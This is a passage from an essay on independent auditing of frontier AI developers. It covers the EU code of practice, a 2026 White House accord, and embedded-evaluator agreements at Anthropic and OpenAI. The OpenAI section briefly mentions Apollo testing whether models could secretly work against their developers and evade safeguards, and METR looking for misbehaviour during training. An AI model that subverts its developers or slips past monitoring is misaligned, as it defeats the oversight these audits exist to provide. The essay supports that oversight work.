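Repeat checks should also transfer fairly well. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's model tests, provided that the company kept the same version of the model available. If an auditor skewed ten results and each had an independent 20% chance of being rerun, there would be about an 89% chance that the second team reran at least one, enough to make an auditor who valued her reputation hesitate.

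Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that took the same measurements with the same equipment, whereas AI has only a few specialised groups, and an expert on biological weapons can't easily replace an expert on deceptive models. Gujarat's auditors could also compare pollution readings with a legal limit, while there is no agreed threshold for how much help with a cyberattack is too much.

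The largest difference is legal power. A Gujarat plant that refused an audit could lose its water and electricity, while a company that volunteers for an audit can usually withdraw. A central fund would do little if the company could refuse to let the assigned auditor in. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for changing how auditors are chosen and paid where the law requires an audit, but much weaker evidence about voluntary schemes.

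### What governments and companies have promised

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring outside scrutiny. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that sign it must undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model is on the market. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows the code is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta had not signed as of January 2026.

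The duty applies only as far as a company can find qualified evaluators. This exception is reasonable in a young field, but it lets a shortage of evaluators weaken the duty and gives companies less reason to help train more.

The code covers more risks than California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the state laws that Brundage and colleagues compared with it. They judged that the code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The state laws fully cover only information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out the social harms.

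Their own plan includes those social harms but was not designed for broader changes such as AI's effect on the economy. An audit under it would therefore reveal little about job losses, even if the auditor had complete access. At best, the audit could be extended to check a company's figures for how much research it had done on the subject.

The main federal development is another voluntary promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and send the reports to an independent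 board committee.

This goes further than the 2023 commitments, which never mentioned audits. The outsiders are to assess whether the company's controls work as intended, which a bounty can't do. They can also report to the board committee instead of the managers whose work they have examined.

But the words "or evaluator" would let a company choose something much narrower than an audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Under its four layers, findings go to the board, but the signatories do not promise to publish them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The signatories did acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and unlike the 2023 signatories, they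 named most of the parts such a law would need.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September, before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei pledged to host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised to do the same.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had begun work under such an arrangement. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

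Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share those details, with internal approval, when a question requires them. METR keeps the team's work separate even from its other staff who work with Anthropic.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, though it can demand redactions within narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified. These terms are much better than those of Anthropic's biology bounty, whose participants need consent to discuss even a jailbreak that the company has fixed.

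Only METR has this much freedom. Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first named embedded evaluator is harder to defend. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic itself lists independence from the company among its four requirements for evaluators. Accenture may still do honest work, but the evidence from Gujarat is a good reason not to rely on that.

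### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The newsletter thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces many of the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether its models could secretly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
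- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't share results about internal-only models with the public.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements.

Apollo's assignment looks most like an audit because it tests four stated claims, including that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but it may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

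Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This rule helps keep rumours out of a report, but it could also keep out a true account of a decision that nobody wrote down. Readers would then have to guess what OpenAI had refused to confirm.

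thezvi welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators but argued that they fall short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat system, and there are limits on whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and had asked to analyse internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example, but its first project covers only one training run.

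The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also regard the agreements as a retreat. They were closely involved in METR's report on Hugging Face, so they know what outside investigators need, although their dispute with OpenAI gives them a reason to be critical. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week, which he found hard to reconcile with Altman's promise.

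OpenAI says the agreements fulfill the White House accord, which seems right because the accord requires so little. The agreements do not yet amount to employee-level access. More may follow, since Transluce and OpenAI plan a second, deeper assessment in early 2027, and METR and OpenAI have tentatively agreed on a broader study of monitoring.

### The case against audits

The most basic objection is that nobody knows how to test AI models well enough. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from test results about a model outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the problem gets worse as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes standards in the field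 as still emerging.

This objection is strong against an auditor who certifies that a model is safe. It is much weaker against one who reports, for example, that a company left 40 serious jailbreaks unfixed for six months, because that finding requires good records but no theory of how models behave. Audits could begin with questions that such records can answer while the science of testing improves. If imperfect tests are a reason to delay audits, they are also a reason to distrust bounties and red-teaming, which depend on the same science.

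Cost is a less serious problem for the largest companies. If a level 2 audit cost $1 million, auditing all nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index every year would cost $9 million annually. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or about $200 million a year, so an audit would take about 0.5% of either company's annual safety spending. A small developer might struggle to afford even a level 1 audit, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the expense might lead some start-ups to abandon products. A law could reduce this problem by requiring full audits only from the most advanced companies.

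The shortage of auditors is harder to solve with money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation at specialist non-profits and government institutes. They estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff, so embedding six evaluators at each of nine developers would require 54 people, more than METR's entire staff.

Even six people may be far too few for one company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team that size would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its scheme with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams backed by decades of established practice. He suggested treating the arrangement as a pilot,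 which is fair. A pilot can still produce useful findings if METR states clearly what it did not have time to examine.

Audits can also give false comfort. Enron and Wirecard received clean audits before their frauds were exposed, yet the public has long taken a clean audit as a guarantee that there is no fraud. An AI company could likewise advertise a level 1 audit of one model as if it covered the whole business. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, its level of assurance and the changes that would make it out of date. Companies already advertise red-team results without most of this information, so requiring it would be an improvement, although many readers would still notice only the headline.

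The most serious objection is capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they examine. The Gujarat case shows how bad capture can get, and that better incentives can greatly reduce it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay for audits, but they don't yet recommend one because there is so little evidence. They wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) still listed funding among the unanswered questions.

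Even a non-profit that takes no money from a company needs its permission to examine the next model, and may soften its criticism to keep that access. Anthropic has promised not to veto METR's reports, but METR would be more independent if it also had a right to keep its access after publishing something damaging.
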